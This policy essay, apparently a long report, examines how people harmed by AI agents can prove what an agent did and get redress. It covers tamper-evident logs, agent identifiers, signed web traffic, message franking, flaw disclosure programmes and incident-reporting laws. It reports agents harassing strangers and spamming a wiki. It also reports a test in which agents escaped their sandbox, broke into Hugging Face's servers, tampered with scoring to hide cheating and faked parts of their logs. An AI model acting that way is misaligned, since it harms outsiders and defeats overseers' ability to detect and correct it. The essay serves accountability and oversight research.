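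| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The rules also flagged 20 of the 298 runs without a violation (6.7%), or 22 of them (7.4%) with structured records.

The overall figure of 63.6% depends heavily on AgentDojo, which supplied 60% of the violations. AgentDojo is also the easiest of the three benchmarks for this kind of system, because its attacks have specific goals, such as sending money to a certain account. One of the promises banned messages containing the benchmark's exact phishing link, which a real provider would not know in advance.

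In customer service, which is probably closer to most disputes between users and providers, the rules caught fewer than one in five violations with ordinary records. Customers often gave or refused consent in conversation, which a fixed rule could not interpret. Most of the improvement came from the agents' new way of asking for approval of an exact action. Of the 110 runs that the rules still missed, 81 depended on whether what the agent told the customer had come from the customer or from the agent's tools.

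The false alarms had a similar cause. In one run, the user asked the assistant to email hotel details to their wife and typed her address into the request. The rule flagged the email because the address was not on the list. Under the insurance system, the provider would have had to pay for an email the user had asked for.

ClawsBench provides little evidence either way because it reports only eight violations. That count may also be too low, because two people who checked a sample of 30 runs found five violations, and the language models had labelled only one of them.

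### What a tamper-evident log can and cannot support

The insurance system assumes that the provider installs the recording software unmodified at every point where the agent uses a tool or receives permission, and that the agent can't bypass it. It also assumes an honest verifier and a working blockchain. Because of the hashes, it doesn't have to assume that the provider will keep the records or hand them over honestly. But a provider willing to falsify a log after a complaint might also be willing to falsify it from the start.

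In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain detects a log that was false when it was written. (They are not the Dai and colleagues who proposed aggregated reporting.) They added a hash chain to one harness (the software that runs an agent, calls tools for it and writes its log) and then made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had altered the log after the harness wrote it.

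Logs can also be incomplete without any deception. In 19 of 28 runs, the widely used harness SWE-agent left out tool calls the model had made, because it recorded neither the replies it rejected nor the rejections. Dai, Yang and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Reading the logs closely did not help much. When groups of three people examined logs, a majority of the group noticed the alteration in 37% of the logs that the researchers had altered, and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. The researchers also kept a second log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two logs worked better, revealing 64 of 66 alterations in one set of tests, with no false alarms among 84 unaltered logs.

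*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a second log is necessary. Suppose an agent's log lists two emails, both of which a person approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log, its hashes and its signatures are identical in both cases, so no method that looks only at the log can tell them apart. The log alone therefore can't support a claim that a person approved every email.

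According to Zhao and colleagues, a claim about an agent is checkable only if someone has specified four things before looking at the evidence: the policy, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that will be used to judge it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

In the paper's main example, a firm claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. The relevant records are the agent's log, the log of an authorization server that issues approvals, and the log of the mail gateway that all outgoing email passes through. The example covers five situations:

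- The only evidence is the agent's settings. They reveal nothing about what it sent in March, so the claim is undecidable.
- All three logs agree that the agent sent a certain email and that a person had approved its recipient and attachment. This email complied with the policy, but the rest still need checking.
- The gateway delivered an email for which the authorization server had issued no approval, although the agent's chat window had recorded a confirmation. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim.
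- The server's log for the relevant hour has disappeared, and no other record shows an approval. Whether that email complied is undecidable.
- The gateway delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. A person may have used the same account, so it is undecidable whether the agent sent the fourth.

A person with a complaint needs less evidence than a company that denies any wrongdoing. One well-documented email is enough to disprove a claim about every email, whereas the company needs a complete record from someone else. If OpenAI had told the moderator in June that its tamper-evident logs contained no visits to DSEwiki, the logs would have been weak evidence. The wiki's own edit history would have been better evidence of the visits, because OpenAI did not write it.

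When records are missing, Zhao and colleagues treat a claim as undecidable, whereas the insurance system requires the provider to pay. These positions are compatible because Zhao and colleagues ask what happened, while Hua and colleagues ask who should bear the loss when nobody can find out. It seems fair for the provider to bear it, since only the provider could have kept the records. But a regulator shouldn't count all such payouts as violations.

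Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, lists the limits of each tool separately. A hash can show that a record matches an earlier version, a signature can show whose key signed it, and an entry in a public log can show that the record existed by a certain time. None of them shows that the record is true. Brömme also suggests a simple measure of how complete a log is:

*C = M / N*,

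where *N* is the number of events that someone should have recorded and *M* is the number of those for which there is a valid record. If a company's rules required approvals for 40 emails and the log contains 38, *C* is 0.95. The figure for *N* has to come from somewhere other than the log, because otherwise a missing event would disappear from both numbers and *C* would always be 1.

A complete log may still lack the details that a complaint depends on. Zhao and colleagues discuss a draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard for AI agents' identities. The draft requires tamper-evident logs, but its minimum fields do not include details such as the recipient of an email. A provider could meet that minimum with a log showing that its agent sent an email on 6 March, but not that the complainant was the recipient.

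### People outside the session

The insurance system's smart contract rejects claims from anyone but the registered user of a session. Suppose the email assistant sends a stranger 500 abusive messages. Because the stranger is not on the list, the provider has broken its promise and the user can collect 0.1 ether. The stranger gets nothing and has no checkpoint to show anyone.

The user might even have caused the abuse. Hua and colleagues accept that some users will provoke violations to collect payouts, and argue that an agent should keep its promises anyway. That may be a reasonable rule between a provider and its customers, but it could mean paying someone who used an agent to harass a stranger.

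A provider could extend the system by sending a signed checkpoint with every email and letting recipients make claims. The checkpoint would contain a hash instead of the trace, so it would reveal little about the user's other business. This would help only people the agent contacts directly, not people it writes about.

Hua and colleagues list the Shambaugh case among real incidents and conclude that their system does not fit it, because a fixed rule can't decide whether a post is defamatory. They built a version of their system for OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun. A more basic problem is that a private person who runs an OpenClaw agent is likely to be both its provider and its user, and so would be depositing money to insure themselves.

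Outsiders do have one advantage over users, because they often have their own records. The edit history at DSEwiki was the sort of second record that Dai, Yang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues recommend, because it was kept by a party the agents did not control. It lacked a reliable link to OpenAI, but there are several proposals for creating such links.

### Agent identifiers and signed traffic

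*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each running copy of an agent a unique identifier, which could be linked to a person or company that answers for it. The paper compares the identifier to a car's licence plate. As with a licence plate, the public need not be able to look up the owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name and release it only when necessary, such as for a court case.

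This would have suited Shambaugh, who wanted to reach the operator without starting a witch hunt. He could have sent his complaint and the agent's identifier to the intermediary, which could have forwarded the complaint to the operator. But the operator would have had to register the agent first. Chan and colleagues note that outsiders' reports could be especially useful for agents that people run on their own computers, because no company monitors those agents. They also acknowledge that someone who deals with an anonymous agent may have no information that would help an investigation.

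*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital credential that an AI agent could show to a website. The website could then verify that it was dealing with an AI agent and check which user the agent was acting for and what that user had allowed it to do. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people log in to one service with an account from another. GitHub could have asked for such a credential when someone set up the crabby-rathbun account, and Shambaugh could then have asked GitHub to pass on a complaint to the agent's user. DSEwiki had no login step where it could have asked for a credential.

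A simpler approach is for agents to sign their web traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft from an IETF working group. An agent signs each request to a website with a private key and includes a web address where its provider publishes the matching public key. The website fetches that key to check the signature. A valid signature proves that the signer held a private key matching one published at that address, but not that the agent is harmless or had permission to act.

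If the posts at DSEwiki had come with signatures that led to an OpenAI web address, the moderator could have known on 2 June which company to contact. The signatures would have been much better evidence than user names anyone could choose and addresses that belonged to Microsoft. But the wiki's software would have had to save them, which is a lot to expect of a site from 2001.

The signatures also might not have shown what the agents wrote. Under the draft, an agent has to sign the name of the website and the period for which the signature is valid, but not the content it sends. Anyone who sees the request can therefore reuse the signature with different content until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. A dishonest website owner could use this to attribute an invented post to a real company. An agent can prevent this by also signing a hash of the content,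 but the draft leaves that optional, partly because most automated traffic only fetches pages.

Signing is optional too. Meunier and Major say that website operators can learn nothing from a missing signature, since most web requests are unsigned. An agent can also abandon one web address and start again with another. A wiki could reject every unsigned edit, but this would exclude people, whose browsers don't normally sign requests. Meunier and Major last updated the draft on 1 September 2026, and it is not yet a standard.

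In a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can keep tamper-proof logs and how to tie their actions to a person's authorization. The planned project would concentrate on the easier problem of agents inside businesses, where the business can control both the agents and the systems they use. It would leave for possible later work the external agents from untrusted sources that website owners and other third parties have to deal with.

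### Receipts from the services that agents contact

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service an agent contacts should write the record of what the agent did. In the protocol, Sello, the agent gives the service a token containing its owner's public key. The service writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the outcome, and hashes of what the agent sent and received. It then encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it, and posts it to a public append-only log. The agent cannot forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's private key.

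A service's signed account of what an agent did gives the agent's owner the independent record that the agent's own log lacks. It helps the service less, because the service already knows what it saw and its own signature does not prove to anyone else who was behind the agent. A third party needs a receipt signed by the agent's provider and kept by the person or site that the agent contacted.

A public log could still protect a website against the accusation that it invented evidence after finding a suspect. If DSEwiki had posted a hash of its edit history every evening, the moderator could have proved that the edits were recorded before OpenAI became a suspect. The hashes would not have proved that the edits were genuine, since someone could have invented them on the day they were hashed. But few people would fake thousands of edits in May in the hope of blaming a company in September.

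Sello has no users so far, and Figuera concedes that services have no particular reason to adopt it. Each receipt takes only about half a millisecond of computing time. More serious problems are that an agent leaves no receipts if it avoids the services that issue them, and that a service could conspire with the agent's operator to issue false ones. The operator of the public log could also withhold some receipts. If it returned only ten of twenty valid receipts, the owner would have no way of knowing about the others.

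### Message franking

Private messages pose another problem. In an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company that runs the service can't normally tell whether a person who reports abuse has made it up. Message franking lets the recipient prove what the sender wrote. Facebook adopted it for its encrypted Secret Conversations, according to *Outside Looking In* (2022), a report on moderating encrypted services. A basic version works like this:

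1. The sender's app generates a random key and uses it to calculate a code from the message, called a commitment. It encrypts the message and the random key together and sends them with the commitment.
2. The company can't read the message. It uses a secret key of its own to stamp the commitment together with the sender, the recipient and the time, and passes everything on.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks it against the commitment. If they don't match, the app rejects the message.
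4. To report the message, the recipient sends the company the text, the random key, the commitment and the stamp. The company verifies its stamp and recalculates the commitment from the text.

If the recipient had changed a word, the commitment would no longer match. The company learns the content of only the messages that people report.

Early designs had gaps. *SoK* (2022), a survey of the field, describes an attack that made it impossible to report an abusive attachment. Most designs also verified one message at a time, although a threat may make sense only as part of an exchange. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) presents a method for reporting selected parts of a conversation, so that a moderator can check the messages' contents and how they relate to one another. This could help in disputes about agents, where a provider may want to know whether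 the complainant provoked the agent into writing something abusive.

Franking reduces senders' privacy, because they can no longer plausibly deny to the moderator what they wrote. In the basic version, only the messaging company can verify the stamp, so a court or an AI developer would have to rely on the company's word. This is less of a problem than relying on the accused provider, unless the same company runs both the messaging service and the agent.

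Franking would have added little in Shambaugh's case, since the post was public and nobody disputed its text. It would be more useful to someone an agent harassed in private messages. That person could prove which account sent the messages, but not that an agent wrote them or who set up the agent.

Unlike an agent that visits a website, the sender of a franked message can't leave out the proof, because the recipient's app would reject the message. A messaging service could likewise refuse messages from any agent without an identifier linked to a responsible person, but it would first have to work out which of its accounts belonged to agents.

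## The case for expert disclosure on the model of software vulnerabilities

Identifying an agent from the traces it leaves takes skill and time. The researchers Von Arx and Byrd did this work at DSEwiki, and supporters of expert disclosure want to make it routine, as it already is in computer security. There, outsiders report flaws privately to the software's maker, the maker fixes them, and a public notice follows.

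### How a software flaw gets repaired

Security specialists call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) sets out requirements for companies that practise it, and ISO, the international standards body, confirmed in 2024 that the standard remains current. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work between receiving a report and publishing it.

A researcher can also ask a coordinator for help, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Suppose a researcher discovers on 1 March that users of a calendar app can read each other's appointments by changing a number in the web address. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and the guide that CERT/CC gives to reporters, the case would go roughly like this:

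1. The researcher reports the flaw and lists the steps: log in as user 41, change the 41 in the address to 42, and read user 42's appointments.
2. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It can decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy.
3. CERT/CC forwards the report to the vendor, the company that makes the app. (A vendor that takes reports directly would acknowledge this one first. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises to do so within three business days.)
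4. The vendor reproduces the flaw by following the same steps with two test accounts.
5. The vendor writes a patch that makes the app check whose appointments they are, and CERT/CC helps to test it. If possible, other companies that use the same code get the patch before the public hears of the flaw.
6. The deadline is 15 April, 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair is unusually hard.
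7. CERT/CC shows the vendor and the researcher a draft a week or two ahead, then publishes a note. The note can include a statement from the vendor, even one that disputes CERT/CC's assessment.

The vendor gets a report it can act on and some time to do so, and the researcher gets a publication date that the vendor can't postpone indefinitely. CERT/CC defends the deadline by arguing that researchers who can't rely on eventual publication often feel they have to go public on their own to force a repair.

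### The proposal for general-purpose AI

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors to bring the disclosure system used for software vulnerabilities to AI. They argue that researchers who find flaws in AI systems often don't report them, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre describes researchers' current options as a discreet email that disappears or a public shaming on social media, neither of which ensures that the flaw is fixed.

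The proposal has three main parts. The first is a standard flaw report, in which researchers would identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it violates, and add tags that help the recipient set priorities. For bad outputs, they should also state how often the outputs appear in response to relevant prompts.

Developers would offer good-faith researchers a safe harbour. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, so a researcher who tests a model thoroughly may be risking a lawsuit or a ban. Under the proposal, a developer would promise to take no legal action unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken its published rules for testing. (Employees who report on their own company need different protection.)

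The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including developers, the companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of it after a delay. In a case like Shambaugh's, one report to the centre could have reached every company whose model the agent might have used.

### A report about unwanted messages

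Several of the same people have since built a working form, *FLARE-AI*. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from developers, security bodies, universities and elsewhere. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including one that has already hurt somebody.

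Suppose a woman receives 46 messages in ten days from an AI agent trying to buy her house, and it keeps messaging her after she tells it three times to stop. The table shows how she might fill in FLARE-AI's main fields, and what an expert with time to investigate might add. The first six fields are required.

| Field | What she can enter | What an expert could add |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Her email address, or no contact details | The expert's own details |
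| System | Unknown | The product and model, if the messages reveal them |
| Time | 3 to 12 November | Exact times from the message files |
| Classification | Harm has occurred; someone could misuse the flaw; no child sexual abuse material | The same |
| Description | "It has written to me 46 times and won't stop." | The agent treats each refusal as a reason to reword its offer |
| Impact | Psychological: harassment | The same |
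| Session identifier | None | None, unless the agent's user provides it |
| Steps to reproduce | None | Tell a test agent to buy a house, answer "stop" from a test inbox, and count later messages |
| Frequency | One case | The agent kept writing in 14 of 50 trials |
| Policy violated | Blank | The provider's rule against harassment |
| People affected | Herself | The woman, and other people who receive such offers |
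| Evidence | Screenshots | Original messages and records of the trials |
| Plans to publish | None | Publication after 45 days |

She can submit the form, since it accepts "unknown" as the name of the system. But developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the person was using it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and the location. She can supply only the location. FLARE-AI also chooses recipients automatically based on the model named in the report, so without a model she would have to guess which companies to send the report to.

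The expert's version is much more useful to a company. An engineer could change something, run the 50 trials again, and see whether the count fell below 14. This is the best argument for expert disclosure, and it applies to harmful behaviour as well as to security flaws.

For now, expert disclosure depends on FLARE-AI, a system still in its early stages. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the system's launch in July, when it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, whose staff review them and can arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

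### What AI companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, up to August 2025. It found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Policies that mentioned AI were most open to reports of flaws that resembled ordinary security problems, such as access to another customer's data. Ten policies accepted reports of harmful or insecure output and twelve excluded them.

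The largest developers have since taken different approaches. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reports and covers some harmful actions by its agents. Researchers can report an attacker's text that hijacks someone's agent, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. They can also report an agent that does something forbidden at scale on OpenAI's own website, or takes another potentially harmful action, if the harm is plausible and material.

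The woman's expert could try that last category. The DSEwiki moderator might have had more trouble, because the programme covers OpenAI's "agentic products", but the agents on the wiki were ones OpenAI was testing. The website category would not have helped either, since the wiki wasn't OpenAI's.

Anthropic's main bounty programme excludes the content of model responses, under a policy dated May 2026. Anthropic asks people with safety concerns to email it with enough detail to replicate the problem. Its list of reporting channels also includes bounties for flaws in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use.

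Google pays up to $30,000 for reporting a single AI flaw. "Rogue actions" qualify, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek reported that alignment issues do not, although Google encourages people to report them by other means. An agent that keeps messaging a stranger because its model misjudges a refusal sounds more like an alignment issue, so the expert would probably have to report it another way.

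Safe harbours have spread too. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that comprehensively protected outside evaluators. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others, or about one in five of all the companies they studied. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that covers tests of a model's behaviour. Companies that adopt it promise to take no legal action and to support researchers if third parties sue them over authorised research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

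Adoption is optional, and HackerOne says that it does not change what a company's programme covers. A researcher could therefore have permission to study harassment by an agent but no programme that would accept the report. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide unilaterally whether a researcher acted in good faith, but Anthropic's policy reserves that decision for Anthropic. It's unclear whether Anthropic's safe harbour protects someone who studies how a model behaves, since the policy excludes model behaviour from the programme.

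### Reproducing and repairing what an agent did

The calendar flaw works every time. An AI agent may respond differently to the same instructions on different days, so one failed attempt to reproduce its behaviour proves little. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

When *p* is 1%, 50 runs give a 39% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and it takes about 300 runs to reach 95%. If agents did that kind of task 100,000 times a day, the behaviour would affect about a thousand people a day. OpenAI's 50% threshold is sensible for choosing which hijacking attacks to pay for, but as a general test of whether a problem deserves attention, it would exclude most harm to strangers. Five of the policies in the study by Piao and colleagues excluded some AI flaws for lack of reproducibility.

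Reporting how often an agent misbehaves, as Longpre and Appel recommend, solves much of this problem. An expert can then show that the agent tends to misbehave, which is enough for a warning, without having to make it misbehave on demand.

A complaint about a particular act needs more than evidence that agents can act that way. In the Shambaugh case, an expert could have given the published soul file to a fresh OpenClaw agent, had a test project reject its code, and repeated this 100 times. Three hostile posts would have supported Shambaugh's warning that such agents can attack people without being ordered to, but they would not have shown that MJ Rathbun acted without orders in February. If the expert had seen no hostile posts, the true rate could still have been as high as 3%. The test agent might also have differed from the original in its model or its soul file.

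Flaws in a model are also harder to repair. The vendor of the calendar app can add one check and be fairly sure the flaw is gone. OpenAI's earlier policy, which Piao and colleagues quote, excluded model safety issues because they "cannot be fixed directly", and Google gave a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules. A developer can retrain a model or filter its actions, but this usually makes bad behaviour rarer without ending it. Longpre and colleagues point out that users often can't see which version of an online service they are using, and that a problem may no longer be reproducible after a repair. The woman with 46 messages could then seem to have made them up.

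I would not conclude from this that disclosure is useless for agents.

Some problems that agents cause come from ordinary software faults, such as a missing limit on how many messages an agent can send to one address. A provider could reproduce that fault and patch it within 45 days, however the model behaves.

### What the injured person gets

Vulnerability disclosure is designed for people who go looking for flaws. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and may close theoretical reports that an AI wrote. This is understandable, since machine-written reports burden projects such as the file-transfer tool curl. A security researcher can produce a proof of concept. The DSEwiki moderator was also a volunteer, but was trying to keep a wiki clean rather than looking for flaws.

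The rewards also go to whoever finds the flaw. If an expert earned $30,000 for explaining why agents harass people, the victims would get none of it. Longpre and colleagues compared the existing forms on nearly 30 kinds of information, but did not include the remedy the injured person wants.

Flaw disclosure and complaints by victims differ most clearly in how they should treat duplicates. Anthropic pays for only the first report of a flaw, and pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. That is fair to researchers, because the second report adds little to the repair. But if the same fault leads an agent to harass 200 people, the second report comes from a second victim, who may need different messages deleted or a different employer told the truth. An aggregated channel also depends on duplicates, although Dai and colleagues say it could use much of the machinery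 of flaw disclosure.

Secrecy can also work against the injured person. Anthropic asks researchers not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until it gives written permission. This protects other users from attackers who would exploit the flaw before it is fixed. But someone an agent has defamed may need to tell an employer, a bank or the police the same day.

### Experts who file for victims

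Supporters can reply that victims don't have to file these reports themselves. FLARE-AI records the people affected separately from the reporter, so an expert could file for the woman with the unwanted messages. The expert would identify the system if possible, run the trials, send the report to a coordinator and tell her the outcome. She would only need to provide the messages and her consent.

Expert disclosure would close much of the gap in skill. The DSEwiki case suggests that it can work, since the researchers established in days or weeks what the moderator could not establish all summer. But they found the wiki two months after the edits stopped and, from the moderator's point of view, by chance, whereas a victim needs an expert who will take the case when asked.

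Coordinators choose which cases to take, and CERT/CC chooses partly by scope and severity. Spam on a wiki that hardly anyone edits might not have qualified in June. If CERT/CC had accepted a report on 2 June and traced the agents to OpenAI, the 45 days would have ended on 17 July, seven weeks before the Reuters story. That would still have been too late to save the moderator any evenings unless OpenAI had acted on the report sooner.

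Experts and victims may also want different things. A researcher may want to publish, while the victim of a hostile post may want fewer people to read it. FLARE-AI lets the reporter decide where a report goes, so if an expert files it, the victim has to rely on the expert's discretion. A service for victims would need a rule that it shares nothing identifying them without their agreement.

A report form could easily include a field for the remedy the victim wants, and a coordinator could forward that request with the technical report. Getting the company to grant it would be harder. A coordinator's main leverage is the threat of publication, which works because customers care about flaws that could affect them. Customers have less reason to care whether a company apologises to one stranger, and a company that has repaired the fault can truthfully announce the repair without responding to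 the victim's request.

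## The case for leaving reporting to companies and insiders

The researchers who linked the DSEwiki posts to OpenAI had to infer the connection from outside, whereas OpenAI could have searched its own logs. Supporters of company reporting therefore want the organisations that hold the execution traces to report what their agents do, and the law to protect employees who disclose what a company has not reported.

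A company can also report incidents that no outsider has noticed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its task and tried to hide it. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would have been less likely to end up on the list.

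### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI later published two reports, one of its own and one by METR and Redwood Research, which it had also asked to investigate. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) summarises them. More than 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to discuss how to pass the test, including ways to cheat. More than 700 joined the attack, mainly to tamper with the automated scoring so that it would not detect the cheating.

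OpenAI had the logs, but it took a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, puts the delay at several weeks and says OpenAI found out only because Hugging Face told it. If so, OpenAI depended on a complaint from the company it had harmed. Unlike the DSEwiki moderator, Hugging Face was well placed to complain, because it is a technology company and could investigate its own servers.

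OpenAI says it disclosed the intrusion publicly the next day, presumably meaning the day after it found out. But the outside investigators had only six days at its offices. OpenAI limited them to the attack on Hugging Face, which excluded the agents' earlier escape and what happened after the discovery. It did not give them access to the internal model that had done most to start the attack, and it had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs.

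The remaining logs were so long that the investigators used AI models to read them. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, said that these models often missed key details or got things wrong. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the agents had also faked parts of the logs of their own activity. Still, the investigators learned why the agents had attacked, which Hugging Face could hardly have worked out from its own servers.

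### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposal to make this kind of reporting routine. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft on 4 August 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report any incident in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation;
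- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would still have to report an event if the agent mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". They would have to preserve the agent's prompts, traces and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved.

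The table applies the draft's deadlines to DSEwiki, assuming OpenAI learned of the posts on 21 June, when visitors from its network first appeared there.

| Step | Deadline | DSEwiki |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | Late June |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | 4 business days | 25 June |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | 21 July |
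| Provide an update on repairs | 90 days | 19 September |

For customers whose data may have leaked, the draft sets a firmer limit of 72 hours, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The agents stopped editing on 22 June, so a notice would have come too late to prevent the damage. But the moderator would have known whom to ask for help with the five-week clean-up, and the public could have read about the episode more than six weeks before OpenAI acknowledged it. This assumes OpenAI would have treated the posts as reportable. It might have argued that its agents needed no authorisation to edit a wiki open to everyone.

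It also assumes that OpenAI would have joined. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member of the Open Secure AI Alliance. In early September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as the current request for comments, so SAFE was still a draft.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents SAFE as a way to learn from incidents without blame or enforcement, and cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics use that system to report near misses in confidence. Reporting also protects them, because the US aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. SAFE has no such protection, so a company that frankly describes a break-in by its agent could create evidence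 for a regulator or the victim's lawyers.

The alliance hopes that companies will take part anyway, since security teams already share information about threats. If the alliance does add a safe harbour, whether victims can still sue will depend on the details. The aviation waiver covers the regulator's penalties but does not stop an injured passenger from suing. A similar rule for AI could spare a company a fine and still let victims sue it for compensation.

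Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared an agent's harness to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison is a little generous, because official investigators take the recorder after a crash, whereas the company would keep the harness and its logs. Dai, Yang and colleagues also found that a widely used harness left tool calls out of its log in most of their runs.

Under SAFE, an affected organisation would receive a notice, but the detailed first report would be confidential. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a former pilot argues that confidential reporting must be paired with public learning. SAFE would do little for Shambaugh, because he is not an organisation, the agent attacked him on its own blog without breaking into anything, and its operator would probably not have joined an industry alliance.

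### What the law requires companies to report

Membership of SAFE would be voluntary. The main legal duties are in the EU's AI Act and three US state laws.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the duty | How fast | Must the company tell victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach | No |
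| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | No |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | Within 72 hours | No |
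| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | Within 72 hours | No |

All of these reports go to public authorities rather than victims. Victims may not be able to see them later, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Other laws sometimes require that victims be told. EU data protection law, for example, requires this when a leak puts people at high risk. But that duty normally falls on the organisation that held their data, which in a case like the July intrusion would be the company the agents broke into.

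The Hugging Face intrusion was a good test of these rules. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees that three of SB 53's four categories do not apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. It thinks the fourth, deception of the developer, could apply, but doubts that it does. The agents did try to hide their cheating from OpenAI's scoring system, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But a report is due only if the deception also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

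OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The paper adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion, because it arguably caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Article 73 of the Act would not have helped, because it covers only high-risk systems and most agents are not high-risk.

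Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent's escape has yet clearly met the American definition. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois will therefore make little difference to cases like this one. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

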